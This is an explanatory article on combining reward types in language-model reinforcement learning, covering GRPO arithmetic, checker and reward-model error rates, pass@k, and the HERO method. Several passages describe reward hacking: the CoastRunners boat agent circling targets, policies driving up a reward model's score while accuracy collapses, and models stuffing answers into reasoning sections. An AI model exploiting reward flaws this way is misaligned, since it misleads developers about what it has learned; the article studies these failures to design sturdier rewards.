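# Mixing reward types in reinforcement learning: exploration and reward hacking

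## What gets mixed, and how a policy learns from it

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving its behaviour a score, called the reward, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus and, usually, to imitate a smaller set of good answers. What the model becomes good at in this stage depends on the reward. Developers now often combine several rewards, such as a program's check of the final answer to a mathematics problem, a preference score for helpfulness, a grade against a written list of criteria, and a small bonus for following a format.

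A mixed reward is a training signal that combines two or more of these types. The mixture affects which answers the model tries during training (exploration) and which flaws in the rewards it learns to exploit (reward hacking). Both effects arise from the arithmetic of the training loop.

### The training loop

The model being trained is a *policy*, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In each training step, the policy writes several responses, called *rollouts*, to each prompt in a batch. The rollouts for the same prompt form a *group*. Reward functions score every rollout, and the algorithm turns the scores into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse a rollout did than its group. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens (word fragments) in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those in rollouts with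 a negative advantage less probable. The next step uses the updated policy to write new rollouts.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) writes text prediction, imitation and reinforcement learning as one formula, in which a coefficient sets how strongly training raises or lowers each token's probability. In text prediction, the coefficient is 1 for every token. In reinforcement learning, it is computed from the reward, so it can be large, small or negative.

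In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports training the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. During the run, the model's score on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

That run used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the workhorse of this kind of training. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

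$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If one of four rollouts is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct rollout and 0.0625 for each of the others. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so when a muddled argument ends in a correct answer, training reinforces the argument too.

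If all four answers fail, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, so the mean and every difference from it are 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. All four advantages are then zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The same happens when all four answers are correct. Wang and colleagues describe recipes, including those of the open models OLMo 3 and Magistral, that discard such groups.

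The formula also uses only the differences between rewards within a group, and the division scales them to a standard size, which matters when reward types are mixed. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 0. This hardly matters for a pass-or-fail check, but with a decimal score, a trivial difference or plain noise can change the policy as much as a solved problem does. Rare successes also get a large weight, so one correct rollout in sixteen has an advantage of 3.87. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this tilt towards prompts with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers as one of the method's biases, and OLMo 3 leaves the division out.

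Two brakes limit the update. A clipping rule cancels the push on a token once its probability has moved too far from what it was when the policy wrote the rollout. The other is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With it, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

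where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The penalty is zero while the two agree and grows without limit as the policy favours responses that the reference model would almost never give. That makes it a guard against degenerate text that happens to score well. It is also an expense, since useful new behaviour is a departure from the reference as well. DeepSeek set $\beta$ at only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Many implementations set it to zero.

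### Four types of reward

Reward types differ in the resources they require, how dense they are, and the direction of their errors. A dense reward gives different scores to most rollouts in a group, while a sparse one gives every rollout the same score in many groups. Errors can be *false negatives*, where the reward rejects a good response, or *false positives*, where it accepts a bad one.

A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check. In mathematics, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key, and in coding, it runs the submitted code against tests. Running the check takes little effort because nobody has to read the response. But someone has to supply the answer key or tests, and many tasks have neither. The reward is also sparse, since each response gets a single 1 or 0 even though it may run to tens of thousands of tokens. On hard prompts, many groups of sampled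 responses receive only zeros.

Answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a probability problem whose answer is 448/15625. The model gave the equivalent decimal, 0.028672, and the rule-based checker marked it wrong because it was not written as a fraction. Tests for code tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong programs, since a program can pass every test and still break on an untested input. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) audited programs that had earned reward from a weak test suite but failed a stricter one, and confirmed close to half of them as wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as timeouts or defects in the stricter tests, so even the count of false positives depends on a second check that can err.

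*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, concludes that the direction of a check's error depends more on what the check tests and who built it than on which family it belongs to. For instance, tests written by a language model often rejected the known correct solution.

Preference reward models cover qualities that no program can check. Judges compare two responses to the same prompt, and a network learns to give the preferred one the higher score. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning the comparison:

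$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. If the two scores are equal, the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by one point, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. If it trails by one point, the loss is 1.31. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, so the scores have no natural zero. Training also doesn't make one point of preference score equivalent to one correct answer, so anyone who adds the two rewards has to choose their relative weights.

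Most of the work of building a preference-based reward happens before the main training starts. In the standard pipeline, people rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. DeepSeek instead used a language model as the judge, asking it about each pair four times with the responses in random order. It kept only pairs with a clear margin, matched the lengths of chosen and rejected responses across the dataset, and ended with 66,000 pairs. The resulting signal is dense because every rollout gets its own decimal score. Even when all the answers in a group are wrong, some score higher than others.

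These models usually err by accepting wrong answers. They learn from what looked good to a judge, and a confident tone or tidy formatting can make a wrong answer look good. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to compressing many human values into one number, which best preserves easily recognised surface features. Gupta and Joshi cite an exception, a mathematics reward model that is strongly biased towards rejection. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second reinforcement learning stage, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

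A rubric reward falls between a check and a preference score. A language model grades the response against a written list of criteria, which *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes as replacing the pass-or-fail check with a judge. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), another language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from reference answers in medicine and science, and labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives one way to compute the reward, in which the grader answers yes or no on each criterion. The response earns the absolute weight of every desirable property it has and every undesirable one it avoids. The reward is this total divided by the sum of all the absolute weights. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the right diagnosis, 3 for explaining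 the evidence, and −2 for recommending a dangerous drug. A response with the right diagnosis, no explanation and no dangerous drug earns (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

Machine-written lists save human annotation, but a language model must then grade every rollout, and accurate graders are more expensive. The reward is fairly dense, with as many possible values as the weights allow. Graders tend to be too lenient. Mahmoud and colleagues compared five candidate graders with a panel of stronger models, and in both medicine and science all five gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit. Typical errors were giving credit when a response met only one of a criterion's two requirements, inferring a claim the response never made, and accepting a response that was on topic but lacked the required point.

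Auxiliary rewards encourage secondary properties such as format, length or variety. DeepSeek-R1-Zero received a format reward for placing its reasoning between designated markers. Its successor, DeepSeek-R1, also received a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language, because the earlier model had mixed English and Chinese. Such rewards take almost no compute. Many are dense, though a format reward no longer distinguishes between rollouts once all of them comply. They measure their own property quite accurately but nothing else, so a wrong answer in the right format still receives the full format reward. They can also compete with the main goal. DeepSeek found that the language reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but kept it because people find the result easier to read.

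The harm an error does depends on whether the policy can learn to trigger it. Suppose a check accepts wrong answers at a rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at a rate $\rho^-$, regardless of what the response looks like. A right answer then earns $1 - \rho^-$ on average and a wrong one $\rho^+$. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the learning signal depends on the gap between them, $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. If both rates are 10%, the gap is 0.8 instead of 1, so the signal is weaker but still moves the policy in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi find that such random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

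The effect is different when the error depends on something the policy can produce, such as a stock opening phrase that a judge wrongly scores as good reasoning. Rollouts with the phrase then score above their group's average, so the update makes the phrase more common in the next batch. For this reason, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) treats a silent false positive as the dangerous event and ties it to reward hacking more directly than a false negative. A false negative leaves a correct answer unrewarded, or teaches the policy a formatting habit such as writing fractions instead of decimals.

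### Two senses of mixing

DeepSeek-R1 mixed its rewards in two ways, though its formulas use a plus sign for both. For mathematics and code, each response received an accuracy reward and a format reward, and their equally weighted sum went into the advantage formula. In the last stage of training, the formula for the total adds a reasoning reward, a general reward and a language reward, but no response received both of the first two. Responses to reasoning prompts received the rule-based rewards. Responses to general prompts received a format reward and a reward-model score, which was for helpfulness on some prompts and safety on others. The language reward applied to all responses.

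When several rewards are summed for one response, their relative sizes determine which rollout in the group scores highest. If every answer in the group is wrong, the format reward may alone determine the direction of the update. When different prompts carry different rewards, GRPO never compares a safety score with a mathematics check, because it computes each group's mean and standard deviation separately. The rewards interact only through the shared parameters, and the risk is that a habit learned on one kind of prompt appears on another. Researchers can learn little about this risk from experiments on summed rewards, or about how to weight a sum from experiments on separate prompts.

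### Measuring exploration with pass@k

Exploration is the range of distinct responses and strategies the policy samples during training. GRPO cannot reinforce a solution that never appears among the rollouts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems at the edge of a model's ability are the most likely to yield no correct rollout.

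The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so pass@k is $1 - (1-p)^k$. In practice nobody knows $p$. Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), showed that putting the observed success rate into this formula gives values that are too low on average. They proposed drawing a larger number $n$ of responses, counting the $c$ correct ones, and computing

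$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and then averaging over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ responses that contain no correct one. With 2 correct responses out of 16, pass@4 comes to 0.45, where the simpler formula gives 0.41. The $n$ responses must be independent draws for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against filling in the number of tests that one program faced.

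Two hypothetical policies show what pass@k measures. The first solves every prompt with probability 0.1 per attempt, so its pass@1 is 0.10 and its pass@16 is $1 - 0.9^{16} = 0.81$. The second solves half the prompts with probability 0.5 per attempt and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is 0.25, more than twice as high, but its pass@16 is only 0.50 because more attempts don't help on prompts it cannot solve. The first policy overtakes the second at seven attempts.

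For a policy trained with groups of 16 rollouts, pass@16 is the expected share of prompts on which at least one rollout passes the correctness check and gives the policy something to reinforce. The broad policy can therefore learn from about four prompts in five, while the narrow one gets no signal from half of its training data, even though it scores higher on a test that allows one attempt.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used pass@k to compare trained models with their base models. It concluded that the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models, and that training had narrowed the range of problems they could solve given many attempts. Pass@k doesn't measure variety among correct answers, so sixteen copies of one correct proof score the same as sixteen different proofs. Lucky guesses can also inflate the score,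 since random guessing on questions with four options reaches a pass@16 of 0.99.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to measure. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent the company trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well.

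The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the race, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the case to a failure of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal. In terms of mixed rewards, the targets were an auxiliary reward that displaced the main one, although by OpenAI's own account there was hardly a main reward to displace, because the researchers wanted the agent to finish the race but did not reward it for finishing. Adding such a reward would have been the obvious fix, but it would have worked only if it outweighed all the points the agent could still collect in the lagoon.

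Language models can also exploit a reward wherever it differs from its purpose, and researchers disagree on how to combine several imperfect rewards. One view is that a verifiable check should take priority and the preference score should settle only what the check leaves open. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) follows this principle by anchoring its graded scores to rule-based correctness. Others argue for more signals, because a response that exploits the flaw in one reward will seldom exploit the flaws in all of them. A third group objects to adding rewards together, because summing and rescaling can blur or erase the differences that each reward captured. The most radical proposal is to train on each reward separately and combine the results afterwards.

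## The view that a verifiable check should lead and the preference score stay confined

Answer checkers for mathematics usually err by rejecting correct answers, while preference reward models usually err by accepting wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers does more damage over a long training run, because the policy can learn to produce more of them. Supporters of this view conclude that the check should decide whether a response counts as good, and that the preference score should be used only where it cannot overturn that decision. Developers have confined the score to prompts without a check, to the last steps of training, and to ranking responses that receive the same verdict from the check.

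### How often each judge is wrong

The error rates behind this argument come from *Hybrid Reinforcement*, which researchers at Meta and the University of Wisconsin–Madison released in October 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They compared several judges on 250 mathematics problems. Half of the problems have answers in formats that checkers handle poorly, and a small language model solves the other half less than 5% of the time. Three language models answered every problem, for a total of 750 responses.

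| Judge | Correct answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| math_reward (verl) | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| math_verify (verl) | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| math_verify (library) | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| general-verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

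The top three judges are fixed rules, two of them from verl, an open-source reinforcement learning package. The general-verifier is a language model that gives a yes-or-no verdict. AceMath-7B-RM is a reward model for mathematics that gives a decimal score. The threshold is the score at which the researchers counted an answer as correct.

The rates imply that about 390 of the 750 responses were correct and 360 wrong. The verl version of math_verify rejected about 120 of the correct ones and accepted none of the wrong ones. At threshold 1, AceMath rejected only about 30 correct answers but accepted nearly 170 wrong ones. Raising the threshold to 7 doesn't solve the problem, because AceMath then accepts fewer correct answers than math_verify does and still accepts almost one in five wrong ones.

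Zero errors in 360 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.8%. The responses also came from models that had not been trained against these judges, and such training reinforces any response a judge accepts, whether or not it is correct. The result covers only answer checkers for mathematics. The audit of leaky test suites showed that weak tests for code accept wrong programs, so the premise has to be established separately for each kind of check.

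The same researchers also trained policies on the AceMath score alone. On problems that had failed the rule-based check, the mean reward rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps and passed 40 by step 150. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, fell from around 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and effectively zero at step 150. With a mixture of checkable and uncheckable problems, accuracy reached about 80% at step 100 but collapsed later.

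However, training on the same AceMath score was stable on two sets of easily checked problems, with accuracy between 75% and 80%. AceMath had learned from problems with checkable answers, so it failed on material unlike its training data. This does not show that learned scores can never support long training. The researchers also list a KL coefficient of zero for the smaller of their two models. If the collapsed runs used that setting, nothing penalised the policy for drifting towards degenerate text.

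DeepSeek saw a similar divergence with its own helpfulness reward model. As training continued, the reward rose while the policy solved fewer programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained only on rule-based rewards, was still improving late in its long run.

### Confining the score to some prompts and some steps

The simplest way to confine the preference score is to use it only on prompts that no rule can check. DeepSeek did this with DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024 and later used as the starting point for DeepSeek-R1. Rule-based checks scored mathematics and code, and DeepSeek used them wherever it could because they are hard to manipulate. For the remaining prompts, a reward model judged whether the response matched a free-form reference answer, or scored the response without one for tasks such as creative writing.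 To make this model harder to exploit, DeepSeek trained it on preference data that included the reasoning behind each judgement.

DeepSeek ruled out learned reward models for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning prompts, including models that grade intermediate steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that such models are open to reward hacking in large runs, and that retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the pipeline. On general prompts, the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before it. The safety reward model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored the reasoning as well, because harmful content could appear there.

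Using preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of the second stage also limited how long the policy trained on them. The Codeforces result supports keeping this exposure short, but it does not establish that 400 steps is short enough. A time limit gives the policy fewer updates in which to learn to exploit the reward model's flaws, but it does not fix those flaws. Rule-based rewards continued during those 400 steps, so the policy was not trained on each reward in a separate stage.

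According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B follow the same overall recipe, ending with mixed training on reasoning and general prompts.

Neither limit helps with a hard mathematics problem on which all the rollouts fail. The check gives GRPO no signal, and the reward model isn't used because the check scores that prompt. Groups in which every rollout fails are common. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight rollouts contains no correct answer with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. If the check also misses correct answers at the rate in the table, the share of groups without any reward rises to 76%.

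### HERO: ranking within each verdict

*Hybrid Reinforcement* proposes a method for these groups, Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization (HERO), which applies both rewards to the same response. The check first sorts a group's rollouts into accepted and rejected ones. HERO then rescales the reward-model scores separately within each set, a step the paper calls stratified normalization. If $s$ is the reward model's score for a response, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among the rollouts with the same verdict, the new reward is

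$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha \cdot \dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the check rejects the response} \\[2ex] (1-\beta) + 2\beta \cdot \dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the check accepts it} \end{cases}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Rejected responses receive rewards between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and accepted ones between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. The researchers set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.05 on easily checked problems and to 0.1 on the other training sets.

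Suppose a group has two accepted responses with reward-model scores of 6 and 2, and two rejected ones with scores of 8 and 1. The reward model alone would favour the rejected response with 8. Under HERO, the accepted responses receive 1.05 and 0.95, and the rejected ones 0.05 and −0.05. Each pair keeps its order, but no rejected response can score above an accepted one. This guarantee requires $\alpha + \beta$ to be less than 1. The paper allows each parameter to be as large as 1, but every setting it tests keeps the sum well below 1.

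The ordering also preserves the check's mistakes. Suppose the check accepts one of four responses, and the highest-scoring response it rejects is in fact correct. The rewards are 0.95 for the accepted response and 0.05, 0 and −0.05 for the others. With GRPO's usual formula, the wrongly rejected response gets an advantage of −0.45, compared with −0.58 under the check alone. HERO reduces the penalty but still makes a correct response less likely.

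HERO's other component is a weight for each prompt. It depends on $d$, the standard deviation of the raw reward-model scores in the group minus a running average of that quantity:

$$w = \frac{w_{\max} + w_{\min}\, e^{-kd}}{1 + e^{-kd}}$$

The final reward is $w \cdot \hat r$. The main text gives $w_{\min} = 0.5$, $w_{\max} = 2$ and $k = 5$, while the appendix gives 0.4, 3 and 6. With the main text's values, a prompt with average spread has a weight of 1.25, and one whose spread is half a point above average has 1.89. The researchers treat a wide spread as a sign of a difficult and informative prompt. The weight also limits the effect of trivial score differences, which stratified normalization stretches to the full range. Raw scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 produce the same normalized rewards as 2, 4, 6 and 8, so only the weight distinguishes the two groups.

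### What HERO achieved

The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base. They first trained each model to imitate 2,000 of its own correct solutions, because reinforcement learning straight from the base model was unstable. They drew the training problems from the OpenMathReasoning collection and sorted them with a rule-based check. The "easy-to-verify" set held 2,000 problems whose generated answers had passed the check, the "hard-to-verify" set held 2,000 whose answers had failed, and the mixed set took 1,000 of each type. An answer can fail because it is wrong or because the check can't handle its format, so the hard-to-verify set probably contains some problems that are merely hard to solve.

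HERO's main competitors were the two rewards it combines, each used alone. The text identifies the check in the baseline as the library version of math_verify, but the results table labels it as the verl version, which has much higher recall. The researchers averaged four tests with easily checked answers, and two others on which GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference. The results for Qwen3-4B-Base, in per cent, were:

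| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | None | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to verify | AceMath alone | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to verify | Check alone | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to verify | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | AceMath alone | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to verify | Check alone | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to verify | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
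| Mixed | AceMath alone | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| Mixed | Check alone | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

HERO has the highest average in every comparison. Its gains are largest after training on easily checked problems, where it beat the check alone by 3.7 points on the easy tests and 9.2 on the hard ones. After training on hard-to-verify problems, its lead over AceMath alone shrank to 1.7 and 2.8 points. The researchers attribute this to the check accepting so few answers there that many groups contain only zeros. With the other model, OctoThinker, HERO's largest lead on the easy tests came after training on hard-to-verify problems, when it scored 41.0 against 35.4 for AceMath and 34.6 for the check. Because the results differ between the two models, it is unclear whether HERO depends on a check that often accepts answers.

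Some of the paper's numbers may be unreliable. The text gives 47.4 as the check's score on hard-to-verify tests, but the table lists 47.4 as the easy-to-verify average and 54.2 as the hard-to-verify average. The AceMath scores on all four easy-to-verify tests are identical to the decimal after hard-to-verify and mixed training, which suggests a copying error. Those scores include 79.6% on MATH500, but in the separate experiment on AceMath alone, accuracy on that test falls to zero on both kinds of data. The two results are consistent only if the table comes from an earlier point in training or from a different setup.

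In the training curves for easily checked problems, the policy trained with HERO ended with a mean score from the check of about 0.75 to 0.78, against 0.63 for the policy trained on the check alone. The preference score therefore helped the policy satisfy the check and did not displace it. HERO also scored higher on MATH500 after 300 steps, at 84.2% against 80.2%. But the MATH500 curves begin at 72.8% for HERO and 69.2% for the check alone, even though both runs started from the same model, so a gap of a few points can arise without any difference in training.

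The researchers also tried weighted sums of the two rewards. With equal weights and training on easily checked problems, the sum scored 58.7 on the easy tests and 61.4 on HardVerify-Math, the 250 problems from the error table. The check alone scored 58.3 and 61.0, and HERO scored 62.0 and 73.2. The equal weighting therefore brought almost no benefit over the check alone, but it did not cause a collapse. Raising the check's share to 90% lowered the easy score to 55.9, which is hard to explain if the reward model's excessive influence was the only problem.

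Another option is to make the check less strict. When the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged whether answers were correct, without any preference score, training on mixed problems gave 58.0 on the easy tests and 63.3 on the hard ones. HERO scored 0.8 points higher on each. After training on easily checked problems, HERO led by 3.9 points on the easy tests and 3.8 on the hard ones. Some of HERO's gain over the strict check may therefore come from recovering correct answers that the check rejects.

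### Which part of HERO does the work

An ablation removes part of a method to measure how much that part contributed. The researchers let the reward model rank only the accepted responses, only the rejected ones, both, or neither. All four runs trained on easily checked problems, and the hard test was HardVerify-Math.

| Responses ranked by the reward model | Easy-to-verify tests | HardVerify-Math |
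|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Accepted only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Rejected only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Both | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Ranking the rejected responses helped more than ranking the accepted ones. The researchers attribute this to the many ways a response can be wrong, which graded scores help the policy distinguish. The rejected set also contains correct answers that the check missed, and scoring those higher is useful even if the reward model cannot distinguish between wrong answers.

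This result complicates the idea that the check leads, because much of the benefit came from differences among responses the check had rejected, where the reward model gives the only guidance. The researchers measured how well AceMath separates accepted from rejected responses in one batch of rollouts. In the median group, a random accepted response outscored a random rejected one 92% of the time, and the mean across groups was 79%. But HERO uses the score to rank responses with the same verdict, which this measurement does not cover.

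A larger reward model made little difference. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter AceMath with a 72-billion-parameter version raised the easy average from 62.0 to 62.8 and lowered the HardVerify-Math score from 73.2 to 71.4. The researchers conclude that the gains come from how HERO combines the rewards. But with 250 problems and one answer to each, a HardVerify-Math score has a standard error of close to three points, so the test cannot detect a difference of 1.8. HERO's 12.2-point lead over the check alone is well beyond that error.

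### When every answer fails the check

HERO limits the reward model's influence by bounding the size of its rewards, but standard GRPO removes information about size when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The following calculation is arithmetic from the two formulas, not a result from the paper.

Suppose four responses all fail the check and have evenly spaced reward-model scores. With $\alpha = 0.05$, HERO's rewards are −0.05, −0.017, 0.017 and 0.05. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 0.037, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the rewards and the standard deviation are both four times as large, so the advantages are the same. Changing $\alpha$ therefore cannot reduce the reward model's influence on this group.

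In the earlier group with two accepted and two rejected responses, the advantages were 1.09, 0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. The best-scoring wrong answer in the all-wrong group therefore gets a stronger push than either correct answer in the half-solved group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the standard deviation for a pass-or-fail reward as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, where $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct. For eight rollouts with at least one success and one failure, it lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it multiplies differences by two to three. In an all-wrong group with $\alpha = 0.05$, the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.05, so dividing by it multiplies differences by at least twenty.

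The prompt weight $w$ also cancels in every group, including those with mixed verdicts, because it is the same for every rollout in the group and multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage. A group whose raw scores differ by hundredths of a point then moves the policy as much as one with large differences.

It is unclear whether the prompt weight cancelled in the HERO experiments. The paper names GRPO as the algorithm and verl as the software but gives no formula for the advantage. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies division by the standard deviation as the feature that sets GRPO apart, so a reader would normally assume that HERO used it. HERO's ablations fit poorly with that assumption. Adding the prompt weight raised the easy average from 60.8 to 62.0 and HardVerify-Math from 69.4 to 73.2. If the weight had cancelled, the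 two runs would have differed only by chance. That is possible with gains of this size, but the researchers may also have left out the division or applied the weight after it. The paper's heading for this step refers to reweighting the advantage, but its formula multiplies the reward.

The tests of $\alpha$ raise the same doubt. After training on easily checked problems, the easy average fell from 62.0 at an $\alpha$ of 0.05 to 60.3 at 0.1 and 59.4 at 0.2. After mixed training, 0.1 did best, scoring 58.8, compared with 56.4 at 0.05 and 58.1 at 0.2. The researchers say that mixed data produces more groups with a single verdict, and that a larger range gives those groups more variation to learn from. But if the division is applied, a larger range would add nothing in those groups and could matter only in groups with both verdicts.

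Without the division, HERO's bound works as intended. Advantages in the all-wrong group would stay within ±0.05, a tenth of the ±0.5 that a plain check gives in a half-solved group, and even a prompt weight of 2 would raise them only to a fifth. Applying the weight after the division makes the problem worse, because all-wrong groups with widely spread scores then get the largest updates.

HERO's stable training curve doesn't show how dangerous this is, because it covers only easily checked problems, on which training with AceMath alone was also stable. A more relevant test would be a long run on the problems where training with AceMath alone collapsed, with a record of how often the check gave every rollout a zero. The paper acknowledges that a policy may still exploit the reward model's remaining biases.

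A stricter form of confinement multiplies the two rewards, so a wrong answer gets zero reward whatever its preference score. *PAPO* (2026) tried this with a reward model that grades the reasoning in a mathematical solution. When that grade was the whole reward, it rose to its maximum of 1.0 during training, which the paper calls complete reward hacking. The product of the grade and the answer check stayed moderate. Some developers similarly reward brevity only in correct answers. But when every response in a group is wrong, multiplying gives them all zero reward, so the policy again learns nothing from the hardest prompts until one of its rollouts succeeds.

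## The view that more signals catch more errors

An answer key for a multiple-choice test covers only the final letter. A correct guess earns as much as a response that works through the problem, even if the check takes priority over a preference score. Supporters of a wider mixture add rewards or penalties for what the first reward misses. A response that exploits one signal then loses credit on another, so the policy gains only from flaws that every signal misses.

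This works only to the extent that the signals make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each accept 10% of bad responses. If their errors are unrelated, 1% of bad responses get past both. If they always err on the same responses, 10% still do, and the second judge adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that gets past both is

$$p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the error rate of each judge and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5 the share is 5.5%, so the second judge removes less than half of the errors instead of nine-tenths.

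A smaller overlap also delays the discovery of an exploit. In a group of 16 bad rollouts, the chance that at least one is wrongly accepted is 81% at a 10% error rate, but only 15% at a 1% error rate. Once a rollout is accepted, GRPO reinforces it and the delay ends.

The added signals also need enough weight. When the total reward is a sum, a response can fail one component and still earn a higher total reward if it gains more from another than it loses.

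### Penalties for known exploits

The most direct design penalises exploits that developers have already seen. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, applied it to questions from medical licensing exams. Their prompt asks for reasoning in one marked section and the answer letter in another. Earlier work had found that models trained on such questions sometimes state the answer in the reasoning section without any real reasoning, or write their reasoning outside it. The composite reward has a penalty for each habit:

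$$R_{\text{total}} = 1.0\,R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

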